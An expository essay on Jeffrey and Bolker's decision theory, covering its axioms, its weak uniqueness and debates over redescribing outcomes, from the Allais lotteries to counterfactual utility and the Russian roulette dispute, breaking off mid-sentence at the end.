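Savage's cook must rank 36 acts, although only three are open to him. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought decision theory did not need the other 33. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), he had agents rank propositions, such as "the egg is rotten" or "I have a six-egg omelet". States, acts and outcomes are all propositions in his theory, and each has a probability and a utility, which he called its desirability. The mathematician Ethan Bolker found axioms for the theory in 1966 and compared it with earlier theories in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967).

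### How desirability works

Two propositions are incompatible if they cannot both be true. If A and B are incompatible, with probabilities P and desirabilities V, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose A has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, and B has probability 0.3 and desirability 0. If the agent learned only that one of them was true, the probability that it was A would be 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The desirability of "A or B" is therefore 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4. In general, a proposition's desirability is the utility the agent expects if it is true.

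A lottery could give A any probability, but in "A or B" each proposition keeps its own probability. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, argues that this means the agent doesn't have to make some strange comparisons. In Savage's theory, an agent may have to rank an act that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads, although the coin has no effect on the weather. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, which Jeffrey considered the theory's main advantage.

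For Jeffrey, an act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, describes someone who must either take a bus to an appointment or walk and arrive a little late. The bus will be very late in heavy traffic, which has a probability of 0.5, and early in light traffic. If arriving very late has desirability −2 and arriving early has desirability 1, then "I take the bus" has desirability 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5. Walking has desirability −1, so the bus is better. The traveller never has to consider an act that would get her there early in heavy traffic and late in light traffic.

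The probabilities of states can also depend on the act, and the value of an outcome can depend on the state. Bradley's example is health insurance. People with insurance may take less care of themselves, and money may matter more to them when they are ill. Jeffrey's theory handles both effects directly:

V(insure) = P(ill | insure) V(insure and ill) + P(well | insure) V(insure and well).

P(ill | insure) is the probability that the agent falls ill given that she buys insurance. To apply Savage's theory, the modeller would have to describe the states and outcomes finely enough to remove both effects, which might mean specifying the agent's habits, the help she could expect from her family, and much else.

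### Averaging and impartiality

Bolker assumes that the agent's ranking is complete and transitive. He also assumes that it is continuous, which roughly means that it does not jump when a sequence of propositions approaches a limit. The two distinctive axioms are:

- **Averaging.** If A and B are incompatible and A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If the agent is indifferent between A and B, "A or B" is exactly as good as each of them.
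- **Impartiality.** Suppose A, B and C are incompatible with one another, and the agent is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C. If "A or C" is exactly as good as "B or C", then "A or D" is exactly as good as "B or D" for every D incompatible with both A and B.

The impartiality axiom concerns a test for equal probability. Suppose A and B both have desirability 10, and C has probability 0.3 and desirability 0. If A has probability 0.2, "A or C" has desirability 4. If B also has probability 0.2, so does "B or C". But if B has probability 0.1, "B or C" has desirability 1/0.4 = 2.5. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two disjunctions exactly when A and B are equally probable. The axiom requires the test to give the same result whichever third proposition the theorist uses. Similarly, Savage's P4 requires that the size of a prize not affect which event seems more probable.

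Averaging is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which applies to mixtures with any probabilities the theorist chooses. Impartiality is harder to defend, because the obvious explanation of its test already assumes that the agent averages utilities by probability, which the theorem is meant to prove. Broome concedes this but argues that Savage's P4 has the same defect. His argument seems fair, since we can infer from an agent's bets which event the agent thinks more probable only if the agent values bets roughly by their expected utility.

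### Why every proposition must be divisible

The objects of preference form a Boolean algebra, a collection that contains "not A" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B. The agent ranks all of them except the contradiction, which is true in no possible world. Bolker's theorem requires the algebra to be atomless, which means that every proposition other than the contradiction can be divided into two incompatible propositions, neither of them the contradiction.

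A small algebra shows why the theorem needs so many propositions. Suppose it contains only A, "not A", the tautology "A or not A", and the contradiction. If the agent prefers A to "not A", averaging puts the tautology between them, and any probability for A strictly between 0 and 1 fits this ranking. Finer propositions provide more comparisons, and an atomless algebra always contains finer ones. Like Savage's P6, this condition rules out finite models. Versions of the theorem for finite algebras exist, but Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, note that they do not include a uniqueness result.

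The algebra must also be complete, meaning that it contains the disjunction of any collection of its members, even an infinite one. Otherwise, it might lack the limits used in the continuity axiom. Mongin and Baccelli point out a tension between the two requirements. The easiest way to make an algebra complete is to include every set of possible worlds, but it then includes sets with only one world, which cannot be divided.

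One algebra that meets both requirements consists of regions of a line from 0 to 1, where two regions count as the same if they differ only by a set of length zero. For a dart that lands somewhere on the line, "it lands between 0.4 and 0.6" is a proposition, and so are "it lands between 0.4 and 0.5" and "it lands between 0.5 and 0.6". "It lands exactly at 0.5" describes a region of length zero, so it counts as the contradiction.

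Bolker proved that, if preferences on a complete atomless algebra satisfy his axioms, there are probabilities and desirabilities that obey the formula above and match the ranking. Every proposition except the contradiction must have positive probability. If A were better than B and B had probability zero, "A or B" would be exactly as good as A, which would violate averaging. Bolker therefore left propositions of probability zero out of the algebra. Broome accepts this for one person, but points out that when several people rank the same propositions, leaving these out requires them all to agree which ones have no chance of being true.

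### No final outcomes

In Savage's theory, outcomes such as a refreshing swim with friends have utilities that don't depend on the agent's beliefs. Broome objects that even the value of a swim depends on beliefs, because a swimmer may get cramp and drown. Suppose a swim with cramp has desirability −1,000 if the swimmer drowns and 0 otherwise, and the chance of drowning given cramp is 1%. "I swim and get cramp" then has desirability −10. If a swim without cramp has desirability 10, and the chance of cramp is 5%, "I swim" has desirability 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 9. If the agent came to believe that drowning was twice as likely given cramp, this would fall to 8.5 without any change in the agent's tastes.

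In an atomless algebra, this process never ends. Drowning can happen in many ways, each of which can be divided further, and the desirability of each is a probability-weighted average over its parts. So no proposition is an outcome in Savage's sense, with a utility that does not depend on probabilities.

Broome applies this point to social ethics. Some economists want social preferences to respect people's preferences about outcomes but not their preferences about risky prospects, because the latter also depend on beliefs, which may be mistaken. Broome objects that this proposal has nothing to apply to if there are no final outcomes. He calls the objection strong but not necessarily conclusive, since complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes.

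### Demski's case against utilities on worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that agents do not need to assign utilities to complete worlds. He attacks a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, an agent's beliefs are about complete and basically physical configurations of the universe, its utility function assigns a number to each configuration, and a computer program could calculate that number to any accuracy from a full description of the configuration. Demski had not seen anyone defend the whole view in writing, but he expected that many people held much of it.

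Demski starts instead from what the agent can think about. Agents infer both quarks and tables from experience, and they can value beauty without knowing how it depends on quarks. If utility were a function of quark arrangements, the function would have to include a way to detect beauty. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can value propositions about beauty directly. A world would be a proposition that settles every question, and an atomless algebra contains no such proposition.

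A mathematician can add worlds back to Jeffrey and Bolker's theory by treating them as points. For example, if propositions are regions of the line from 0 to 1, the desirability of each region is the probability-weighted average of some function defined at the points. But changing this function at one point changes none of the averages, so the agent's preferences do not determine a utility for any single world. This supports Demski's claim that someone can evaluate propositions without evaluating worlds.

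His argument about computation concerns an agent who gets 10 units of utility for pushing a button on any day and −10 for never pushing it. Each possible history can be written as an infinite string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the push and a 0 on every other day. No program can calculate this utility function. To output −10 for the string of all zeros, the program would have to stop after reading finitely many digits, and it would then also output −10 for a string with a 1 further along.

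Demski replies that the agent needs only an expectation, which can be easy to update. Suppose she gives a probability of 1/2 to never pushing the button, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to pushing it on the second, and so on. Her expected utility starts at 0. After one day without a push, the probability of never pushing rises to 2/3, so her expected utility falls to about −3.3, and after two days it is −6. Pushing the button is worth 10, so she would push it immediately.

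In a review of Demski's essay, Vanessa Kosoy shows that this depends on the choice of probabilities. Suppose a computer program is chosen at random, and the button is pushed if and when it halts. The probability of any finite stretch of history is easy to calculate, but no program can calculate the probability that the button is ever pushed. The agent's expected utility is then as uncomputable as the utility function. Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities, and says that a full account would have to explain how the agent constructs propositions and updates their desirabilities.

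Demski later said he had combined three separate points: that beliefs can be about events without worlds, that utilities can be too, and that uncomputable utilities then seem less strange. Kosoy's example weakens only the third point.

### What the preferences leave open

Bolker's theorem determines probabilities and desirabilities less tightly than Savage's. The two descriptions below fit exactly the same preferences.

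| | P(A) | V(A) | P(not A) | V(not A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Second description | 0.75 | 2/3 | 0.25 | −2 |

We get the second description from the first by multiplying each proposition's probability by 1 + V/2, where V is its desirability, and dividing its desirability by the same number. This works for every proposition in the algebra, as long as all desirabilities are above −2.

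1. The new probability of a proposition is P + PV/2. Both P and PV add up over incompatible propositions, so the new probabilities do too. The tautology has desirability 0, so its probability is still 1.
2. The product of probability and desirability has not changed, so the new numbers still obey the desirability formula.
3. The new desirability, V/(1 + V/2), rises whenever V rises, so the ranking stays the same.

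The general rule uses 1 + cV for any number c that keeps this expression positive for every proposition. The modeller may also multiply all the desirabilities by a positive constant. (This assumes that the tautology's desirability is set at 0.)

The two descriptions differ on whether A is more probable than "not A". Savage could settle the question by offering the same prize on each and seeing which bet the agent prefers. Jeffrey's theory has no such bets, because a prize that comes with A also brings whatever is good or bad about A. Preferences do determine the relative probabilities of equally desirable propositions, since switching from one description to the other multiplies their probabilities by the same number.

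The amount of freedom depends on the range of desirabilities. If they run from −1 to 1, c can be any number strictly between −1 and 1, and the probability of A can be anything between 0 and 1. If they run from −100 to 100, c must lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so the probability of A must be between 0.495 and 0.505. If they have neither an upper nor a lower bound, c must be 0. The probabilities are then unique, and the desirabilities are unique up to positive linear transformation.

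Jeffrey's theory allows unbounded utility, unlike Savage's, because each proposition keeps its own probability. For example, incompatible propositions with desirabilities 2, 4, 8 and so on cause no trouble if their probabilities are 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and so on, because the products of desirability and probability add up to 1. But unbounded preferences are hard to characterize. Broome notes that they cannot have a best or worst proposition, but that some bounded preferences also have neither. Jeffrey found an exact condition for preferences to be unbounded, which Broome considers hard to grasp intuitively.

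James Joyce, following a suggestion of Jeffrey's, restored uniqueness by adding separate judgements about which propositions are more probable, and an axiom linking these judgements to the agent's preferences. Mongin and Baccelli object that this abandons the traditional aim of deriving beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce accepts this because he denies that the laws of rational belief rest on those of rational desire. Savage's theory did not fully achieve the traditional aim either, since its probabilities are unique only if utility does not depend on the state. Joyce's extra judgements at least make the theorist's assumptions about the agent's beliefs explicit.

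### Is it a general framework?

Bradley prefers Jeffrey's theory to Savage's because it leaves people freer to describe their decisions in ways they find useful. Mongin and Baccelli doubt that the theory can serve as a general framework for decision theory. They complain that it removes the distinction between acts, states and outcomes instead of explaining it. Bolker admitted that "we blur the often useful distinction among acts, consequences and events". Bradley answers that the distinction depends on who is deciding. Rain is a state for a farmer but an outcome for a shaman who performs rain dances.

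Savage's acts are hard to recover once they are gone. Jeffrey once suggested representing an act as a conjunction of conditionals, such as "if S₁ then O₁, and if S₂ then O₂". In ordinary propositional logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Schwarz (2016), in *Overlapping acts*, shows how this can go wrong. Consider two acts with these probabilities for each combination of act, state and outcome:

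| Act | S₁ | S₂ |
|---|---|---|
| First act | O₁ (0.1) | O₂ (0.4) |
| Second act | O₁ (0.4) | O₃ (0.1) |

Given the first act, O₂ has a probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But the conjunction meant to represent the first act is also true if the agent performs the second act and S₁ holds, so the probability of O₂ given the conjunction is only 0.4/0.9 = 4/9.

Bradley adds a different kind of conditional to the algebra, which lets him state Savage's formula, in which the value of an act is the sum, over all states, of each state's probability multiplied by the desirability of that state together with its outcome. Mongin and Baccelli reply that Bolker's weak uniqueness result undermines the formula. For instance, there might be two equally probable states, each with desirability 0. If one act leads to a desirability of 1 in one state and −1 in the other, and a second act leads to 0 in both, then both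 acts have value 0. The transformation used above preserves the states' probabilities but changes 1 to 2/3 and −1 to −2, so the first act's value falls to −2/3 while the second's stays at 0. The formula therefore ranks the acts differently under two descriptions that Bolker's theorem treats as equivalent.

Joyce's version of the theorem avoids this problem, and Mongin and Baccelli say that Bradley could adopt it if he accepts its philosophical drawbacks. Their other objections are harder to answer. Excluding propositions of probability zero causes problems in game theory and in decisions made over time, where an agent may need to plan for something she was certain would not happen. Modellers who dislike Savage's infinite set of states can use Anscombe and Aumann's framework instead, but there are few comparably strong alternatives to Bolker's theorem.

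Savage's preferences are dispositions to choose, which an observer can hope to detect. Elliott (2017) points out in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that Jeffrey's preferences are closer to desires, since people rank many propositions that they could never choose to make true. This is a drawback for anyone who hopes to explain beliefs and desires in terms of behaviour, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a person's attitudes fit together.

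### Probabilities for one's own acts

Savage's theory assigns probabilities to sets of states, and each state is compatible with more than one act. No set of states is therefore equivalent to "I take the bus", so the theory assigns that proposition no probability. Elliott notes that the same is true of "I will eat dinner tomorrow" if that depends on what the agent chooses. Jeffrey's theory assigns probabilities to both propositions.

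Some philosophers think Savage's theory is right about this. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that it is absurd for people to assign probabilities to acts they are free to do or not do, and that such probabilities play no part in rational decisions. He also argued that people who lack these probabilities must lack probabilities for anything that depends on their choice. Suppose the traveller thinks she has a 50% chance of being late if she takes the bus, and is certain to be late if she walks. If she also gave being late an overall probability of 0.6, she would have to give taking the bus a probability of 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

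Elliott replies that an agent may still have a probability even if it plays no part in the decision. In Savage's theory, preferences about events outside the agent's control play no part either, but people plainly have them. Even while deciding what to drink, Elliott can be confident from experience of choosing something with caffeine. If Spohn were right, Elliott could be confident about the choice before and after making it, but would have no degree of confidence while making it. The standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence does not allow probabilities to disappear and come back like this.

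Elliott finds a weaker claim by Wlodek Rabinowicz more plausible. On this view, people may have these probabilities but either cannot or should not consult them while deliberating.

Jeffrey's theory can accommodate the idea that an act's probability shouldn't affect its desirability. The desirability of taking the bus is an expectation given that the traveller takes it, so it does not depend on how likely she is to do so. The probability matters only for propositions such as "I take the bus or I walk", which has desirability −0.6 if she thinks the bus is 80% likely and −0.9 if she thinks it is 20% likely. Jeffrey's theory treats this disjunction as the news that she will do one or the other. Someone who read it as an offer of both options might say that it was as good as the better one, rather than an average of the two. But the theory does require her to give every act she ranks a positive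 probability, because the desirability of walking is undefined once she is certain that she will not walk.

A more serious worry is that an act can be good news without being a good choice. Broome considers someone who plays a one-off game against her twin. She gets 5 if both act nice and 1 if both act nasty. If only one acts nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose she thinks there is a 90% chance that her twin will act as she does. "I act nice" then has desirability 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5, and "I act nasty" has desirability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. Yet her choice does not affect her twin's, and she gets more by acting nasty whatever her twin does. Broome says most people conclude that she ought to act nasty.

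Broome's solution is to treat the theory as an account of value instead of choice. If the player learned that she was going to act nice, she would have reason to be pleased. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* favours Jeffrey's framework because it covers everything the agent can entertain and nothing she thinks impossible. The paper separates the framework from the decision rule, so the player can have probabilities and desirabilities for all these propositions without having to choose the most desirable act. A causal rule would use the same probability q that her twin acts nice, whatever she does. Acting nice is then worth 5q and acting nasty 1 + 6q, so acting nasty is better for every value of q.

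## Describing outcomes by everything the agent cares about

Jeffrey's theory lets agents attach value to any proposition they can entertain. Applied decision theory has often been more restrictive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that expected utility theory originally focused on monetary outcomes, and many economists and psychologists still describe outcomes by money or material goods alone.

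Describing outcomes only as amounts of money is arbitrary, because people want money mostly for what they will do with it, which is uncertain. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak reports an objection by Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg that money is itself a gamble over further outcomes. People who end up with the same goods may also have fared differently by their own standards. Someone who sells a concert ticket for $50 and someone who decides not to spend $50 on one both end up with $50 and no ticket, but only the seller has given something up.

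The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses this example in a blog post, *Localism in decision theory*. He uses "localism" for the view that outcomes may include only a fixed list of features, such as money, status or well-being, and must leave out the act that led to them, the state, and the agent's other options. Schwarz thinks people often care about what localism leaves out, and that this is not irrational.

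Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, calls the disagreement between economists and philosophers largely verbal. Economists want to derive laws of supply and demand, which is easier if people value goods the same way regardless of how they got them. Philosophers usually want a general account of how people should act, given their goals and information. For that purpose, utility has to represent everything the agent ultimately cares about, including fairness, just as the omelet table has to include the washing-up.

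Fine-grained outcomes can also help explain what is wrong with some choices. A poker player who takes bad risks for the thrill is not necessarily irrational. But many players also want to make money in the long run, and that desire conflicts with their desire for the thrill. A model that records only the money from one hand leaves out both desires.

### Risk as part of the outcome

Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers a lottery with an 80% chance of £0 and a 20% chance of £1,000. Its average payoff is £200, but a cautious person might prefer £100 for sure. Economists usually explain this by assuming that extra money matters less to people who already have more. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities 0, 1 and 4, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8, which is less than the sure £100's utility of 1.

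This explanation leaves out risk. Someone could value every pound equally and still dislike gambling. If the outcomes include the risk she ran, the model can represent that dislike directly. Suppose each pound adds 1 to her utility, and running the risk lowers it by 120 whether she wins or loses. The lottery's expected utility is then 200 − 120 = 80, so she prefers the £100.

Paul Weirich has defended this treatment of risk since the 1980s. *Risk's place in decision rules* (Weirich 2001) applies it to cases in which the agent has no definite probabilities. For such cases, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin had designed a decision procedure outside the expected utility framework. Weirich argues that the framework can "give risk its due" if outcomes are broad enough. But an outcome such as "£0 after running this risk" then includes part of the lottery, which raises the question of whether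 a constant act could ever yield it.

### The Allais lotteries

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices that many people make in a way no utility of money can explain. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, set them out with an urn of 100 numbered balls and prizes in millions of French francs:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
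|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose A over B and D over C. A guarantees a fortune, so the agent may be unwilling to accept even a 1% chance of getting nothing in exchange for a chance of winning 500. The agent gets nothing in 89% of cases under C and 90% under D, so the larger prize matters more.

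Set u(0) = 0. Preferring A to B requires u(100) > 0.1u(500) + 0.89u(100), which simplifies to 0.11u(100) > 0.1u(500). Preferring D to C requires 0.1u(500) > 0.11u(100). No values of u(100) and u(500) satisfy both. The choices also violate Savage's P2. Within each pair, the two options pay the same on balls 12–100, and changing that common prize from 100 to 0 should not affect the preference. (Allais himself stated only the probabilities, so his target was von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The urn turns the example into one about P2.)

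A defender of fine outcomes can reply that the two zeros on ball 11 are different outcomes. Someone who chose B and drew ball 11 gets nothing after passing up a certain 100, while someone who chose D and drew the same ball passed up only an 11% chance of 100.

Suppose u(0) = 0, u(100) = 1 and u(500) = 1.5, and let "nothing after passing up a certain 100" have utility −r. The expected utilities are then:

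- A: 1
- B: 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01r = 1.04 − 0.01r
- C: 0.11 × 1 = 0.11
- D: 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15

D is better than C, and A is better than B if r, the loss on that one outcome, is greater than 4. In that case, both of Allais's choices maximise expected utility.

A loss of 4 is large, four times the difference in utility between nothing and 100 million francs. But the figure depends on the other utilities. If u(500) is 1.2, D still beats C, by 0.12 to 0.11, and any loss greater than 1 makes A better than B.

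Baccelli and Mongin object that this redescription is incomplete. If regret counts on ball 11, it should also count on balls 1–10, where anyone who chose A or C has missed out on 500. In fact, regret about what the other option would have paid on the same ball cannot explain the choices. Both choices are between 100 and 500 on balls 1–10 and between 100 and 0 on ball 11, and there is nothing to regret on the remaining balls. Such regret therefore changes the difference between A and B and the difference between C and D by the same amount.

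The redescription works only if the agent minds having passed up a certainty, rather than just having missed a prize. People can have this attitude, but it is more specific than regret. Baccelli and Mongin conclude that the theories of regret and disappointment they consider can either preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

### Fairness and forgone options

Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children is easier for defenders of fine outcomes to handle. She would rather toss a fair coin than simply give the treat to either Abbie or Ben. If the only outcomes are "Abbie gets the treat" and "Ben gets the treat", the expected utility of tossing the coin is halfway between the utilities of those two outcomes, so it cannot be higher than both.

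The problem disappears once outcomes include how the child got the treat. If giving it directly to Abbie has utility 1, giving it directly to Ben has utility 1.2, and a fair procedure adds 0.5 either way, then tossing the coin has expected utility 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1.7 = 1.6. This redescription is more convincing than the one for Allais's lotteries because the mother can easily say what she cares about and the numbers don't have to be extreme.

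Outcomes may also need to include options that the agent turned down. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example of Broome's. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, and rather go mountaineering than stay at home. His preferences seem to form a cycle. But Maurice says that staying at home would make him look like a coward if he could have gone mountaineering. If staying at home instead of going mountaineering is a different outcome from staying at home instead of visiting Rome, he has a transitive ranking of four outcomes:

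1. Home instead of Rome
2. Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Home instead of mountaineering

Broome fears that if every such redescription were legitimate, transitivity would rule out nothing, so he would distinguish outcomes only where it is rational to prefer one to the other. For James Dreier, it matters whether Maurice really cares that mountaineering was the alternative. His preferences may be rational if he does, but they are not if he simply failed to notice the cycle.

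Schwarz accepts no such limits. Someone might prefer x to y although reason requires her to be indifferent. When she chooses x, she does what she should, given her desires. Schwarz therefore thinks her utility function should give x the higher number, and that any criticism should be of her desire rather than her choice.

### Complete worlds

In the richest outcome space, each outcome is a complete possible world, which includes everything that would be true if the agent chose a given act. The model then leaves out nothing the agent cares about, however strange her goals. Schwarz also mentions David Lewis's proposal to group together all the worlds that the agent values equally. This gives far fewer outcomes and still omits nothing that matters to her. But the modeller must already know the agent's values to construct this space, so nobody could use it to discover them.

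Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) point out in *Counterfactual Desirability* that when Savage's theory is used with coarser outcomes, the act that maximises expected utility in the model may not be the one that would maximise it if outcomes were fully described. Jeffrey's averaging formula avoids this problem because it gives the same recommendations however the modeller divides up the possibilities.

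### What would have happened otherwise

A description of everything that happens may leave out what would have happened otherwise. Bradley and Stefánsson give the example of someone who turns down a secure job for an exciting one and then becomes unemployed. Unemployment may be worse for her because she could have had the secure job.

Regret could explain this, but it does not explain their other example, from Peter Diamond. A hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, with equal needs and equal rights to treatment. Ann gets the kidney and Bob dies. Most people would think this less bad if the hospital had held a fair lottery, because Bob would at least have had a chance. Saying that he had a chance seems to mean that he would have got the kidney if some random event, such as a coin toss, had turned out differently.

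Bradley and Stefánsson therefore extend Jeffrey's theory to include propositions about what would have happened otherwise. An agent can then distinguish two situations in which Ann gets the kidney after a coin lands heads. In one, Bob would have got it if the coin had landed tails. In the other, Ann would have got it anyway. An agent who finds the first situation better can maximise desirability while preferring a lottery to giving the kidney directly to either patient.

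It does not maximise expected utility in their sense, which requires two further assumptions, separability and ethical actualism. Separability says that a comparison between two options should depend only on the states in which they differ. Savage's P2 and the independence axiom are versions of this. Ethical actualism says that only what actually happens matters.

The economist Paul Samuelson defended a form of separability by appealing to ethical actualism. A coin that lands heads cannot also land tails, so he saw no reason why the outcomes under tails should affect a comparison of the outcomes under heads. Broome similarly asked how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. Bradley and Stefánsson show that neither separability nor ethical actualism implies the other. Both are necessary for expected utility and, given the rest of Jeffrey's theory, jointly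 sufficient. Bradley and Stefánsson find both too restrictive and conclude that rational agents need not maximise expected utility.

Schwarz could describe the same preference as maximising expected utility over fuller outcomes. He agrees with Bradley and Stefánsson that people may rationally value a fair chance, so they differ mostly over what "expected utility" means. But the example is a problem for one approach that keeps outcomes coarse, Lara Buchak's theory, which changes how an agent weighs the outcomes of a gamble. Her theory never values a lottery above its best prize, so if the prizes are simply "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", it cannot explain why anyone would prefer the lottery to giving the kidney to either person outright.

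### Listing the result of every decision

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) make what would have happened under other choices part of every outcome. Their main example is a doctor who must choose between a standard treatment and a new drug. For each patient, an outcome specifies which treatment the doctor chooses and whether the patient would survive on each treatment.

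If an outcome includes the chosen treatment and the result each treatment would have, two treatments and two possible results give eight outcomes. An ordinary utility function distinguishes only four, because it depends only on the chosen treatment and its actual result. What the other treatment would have done matters to a doctor who believes in doing no harm. If a patient dies after taking the new drug, she may want to distinguish between a patient who would have died anyway and one whom the standard treatment would have saved.

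Koch and colleagues apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over these larger outcomes, and the original theorem carries over directly. Preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some function u(d; y₀, y₁), where d is the decision and y₀ and y₁ are the results of the two treatments. As before, u is unique up to positive linear transformation.

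Each lottery comes from applying a policy to a population, so the agent must compare different policies in different populations, such as one policy in one city with another policy elsewhere. She must even rank policies that only an oracle could carry out, such as giving the drug to exactly the patients it would save.

These comparisons help to determine the utilities. If the agent ranked only policies for a single population, the theorist could add to u any amount that depended on y₀ and y₁ but not on d without changing the ranking. The same is true of raising the probability of one type of patient and reducing the scale of utility for that type, as in the earlier example of state-dependent utility. To find a unique utility function, the theorist again needs the agent to rank options that nobody could actually have.

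The framework can represent the majority choices in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, where people preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Koch and colleagues use a formula that David Bell proposed in 1982. An agent who gets x when the other option would have paid y has utility x + 1 − e^(−λ(x − y)), so doing worse than the other option lowers utility more than doing better by the same amount raises it. If the lotteries are independent and λ is at least 0.003, both majority choices maximise expected utility.

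These choices violate the independence axiom when the outcomes are only amounts of money. In the larger space, "nothing after choosing the first lottery" and "nothing after choosing the second" are different outcomes. The extra chance of nothing in the second pair is therefore not common to both lotteries, so the axiom does not apply.

Regret can explain these choices, unlike those in the urn version of Allais's example, because the lotteries are now independent, so someone who gets nothing from one may have missed a prize in the other. But Bell's formula has extreme implications here. With λ = 0.003, getting nothing when the other lottery would have paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000.

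### The Russian roulette dispute

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, argue that utilities of this kind can give absurd advice. Someone must play one of two games. The status quo gives a 1/6 chance of death, and the alternative gives a 1/7 chance. To represent the principle of doing no harm, they count a death caused by switching as twice as bad as a life saved by switching is good. If the two games are independent, the possibilities are:

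| Result | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Survives either game | 30/42 | 0 |
| Dies in either game | 1/42 | 0 |
| Survives only the safer game | 6/42 | 0.5 |
| Survives only the riskier game | 5/42 | −1 |

The expected value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21. The rule therefore recommends the game with the higher chance of death.

Gelman and Mikhaeil say that utilities which depend on unrealised results violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They illustrate the problem with an agent who assigns $100 a utility of 1 and $0 a utility of 0, and who reduces the value of any lottery by 10% because she dislikes uncertainty. A 60% chance of $100 is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to her. Another lottery gives her $100 with probability 1/2 and otherwise a further lottery with a 20% chance of $100. Her overall chance is still 60%, but she applies the 10% reduction twice, so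 the value falls to 0.531.

Koch and colleagues reply that such preferences violate the axioms only if they are preferences between lotteries over realised results. They are consistent as preferences over the larger outcomes, and whether they are sensible depends on the decision. An ordinary utility function with a large enough penalty for switching would also rank the riskier game higher, but nobody would take this as an objection to ordinary utility.

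They offer a case with the same numbers in which the advice seems more reasonable. A judge must either release a defendant or impose cash bail, which may keep the defendant in jail. Police would rearrest 1/6 of defendants after release and 1/7 after bail. If a defendant's results under the two options are independent, bail prevents rearrest for about 14% of defendants and causes it for about 12%. A judge who gives more weight to the harm the state does than to the crimes it prevents may prefer release.

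This reply succeeds against the charge of inconsistency, but consistency is a weak requirement in such a large space. Amit Sawant and Mats Stensrud had objected that these utilities can produce cycles, and Koch and colleagues give an example. Three treatments each give one of three health scores with equal probability:

- Treatment a: 2, 4 or 9
- Treatment b: 1, 6 or 8
- Treatment c: 3, 5 or 7

A doctor might care only about having picked the treatment with the higher score. If the scores are independent, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with probability 5/9, so her choices between pairs form a cycle. In the larger space they do not, because choosing a over b is a different outcome from choosing a over c. The same move made Maurice's preferences transitive, but it doesn't tell the doctor which of the three treatments to use.

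She could instead evaluate all three at once, with a utility function that takes account of all three results. The resulting ranking is always transitive, but whether a ranks above b may depend on c.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's own remedy is to treat the result of each game as a chance of survival rather than a fixed but unknown fact about the player. The chances are 5/6 and 6/7, so switching is worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, and the rule recommends it. They contrast roulette with a choice between two snakebite antidotes. One fails for the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and the other for the 1/7 with a different condition. The probabilities are the same as in roulette, but the results depend on lasting facts about each patient. Switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved, so they allow that the doctor might reasonably refuse to switch.

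Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to extend a utility function from results to chances. If 1 stands for survival and 0 for death, another formula for the value of switching is 0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁). It agrees with the table in all four cases, but gives −1/21 again when y₀ is 5/6 and y₁ is 6/7. They also show that the remedy can violate the independence axiom over the larger outcomes.

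The difference between roulette and snakebite still seems important. In roulette, the "victims" of switching are just the people for whom one spin of the cylinder would have gone well and another badly. Koch and colleagues' outcomes do not record whether the results depend on chance or on facts about the person. If outcomes should include everything the agent cares about, their space may still be too coarse.

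### What data can settle

The figure of −1/21 also depends on the assumption that the two games are independent. Let x be the probability that the player survives only the riskier game. The probability of surviving only the safer game must then be x + 1/42, so switching is worth
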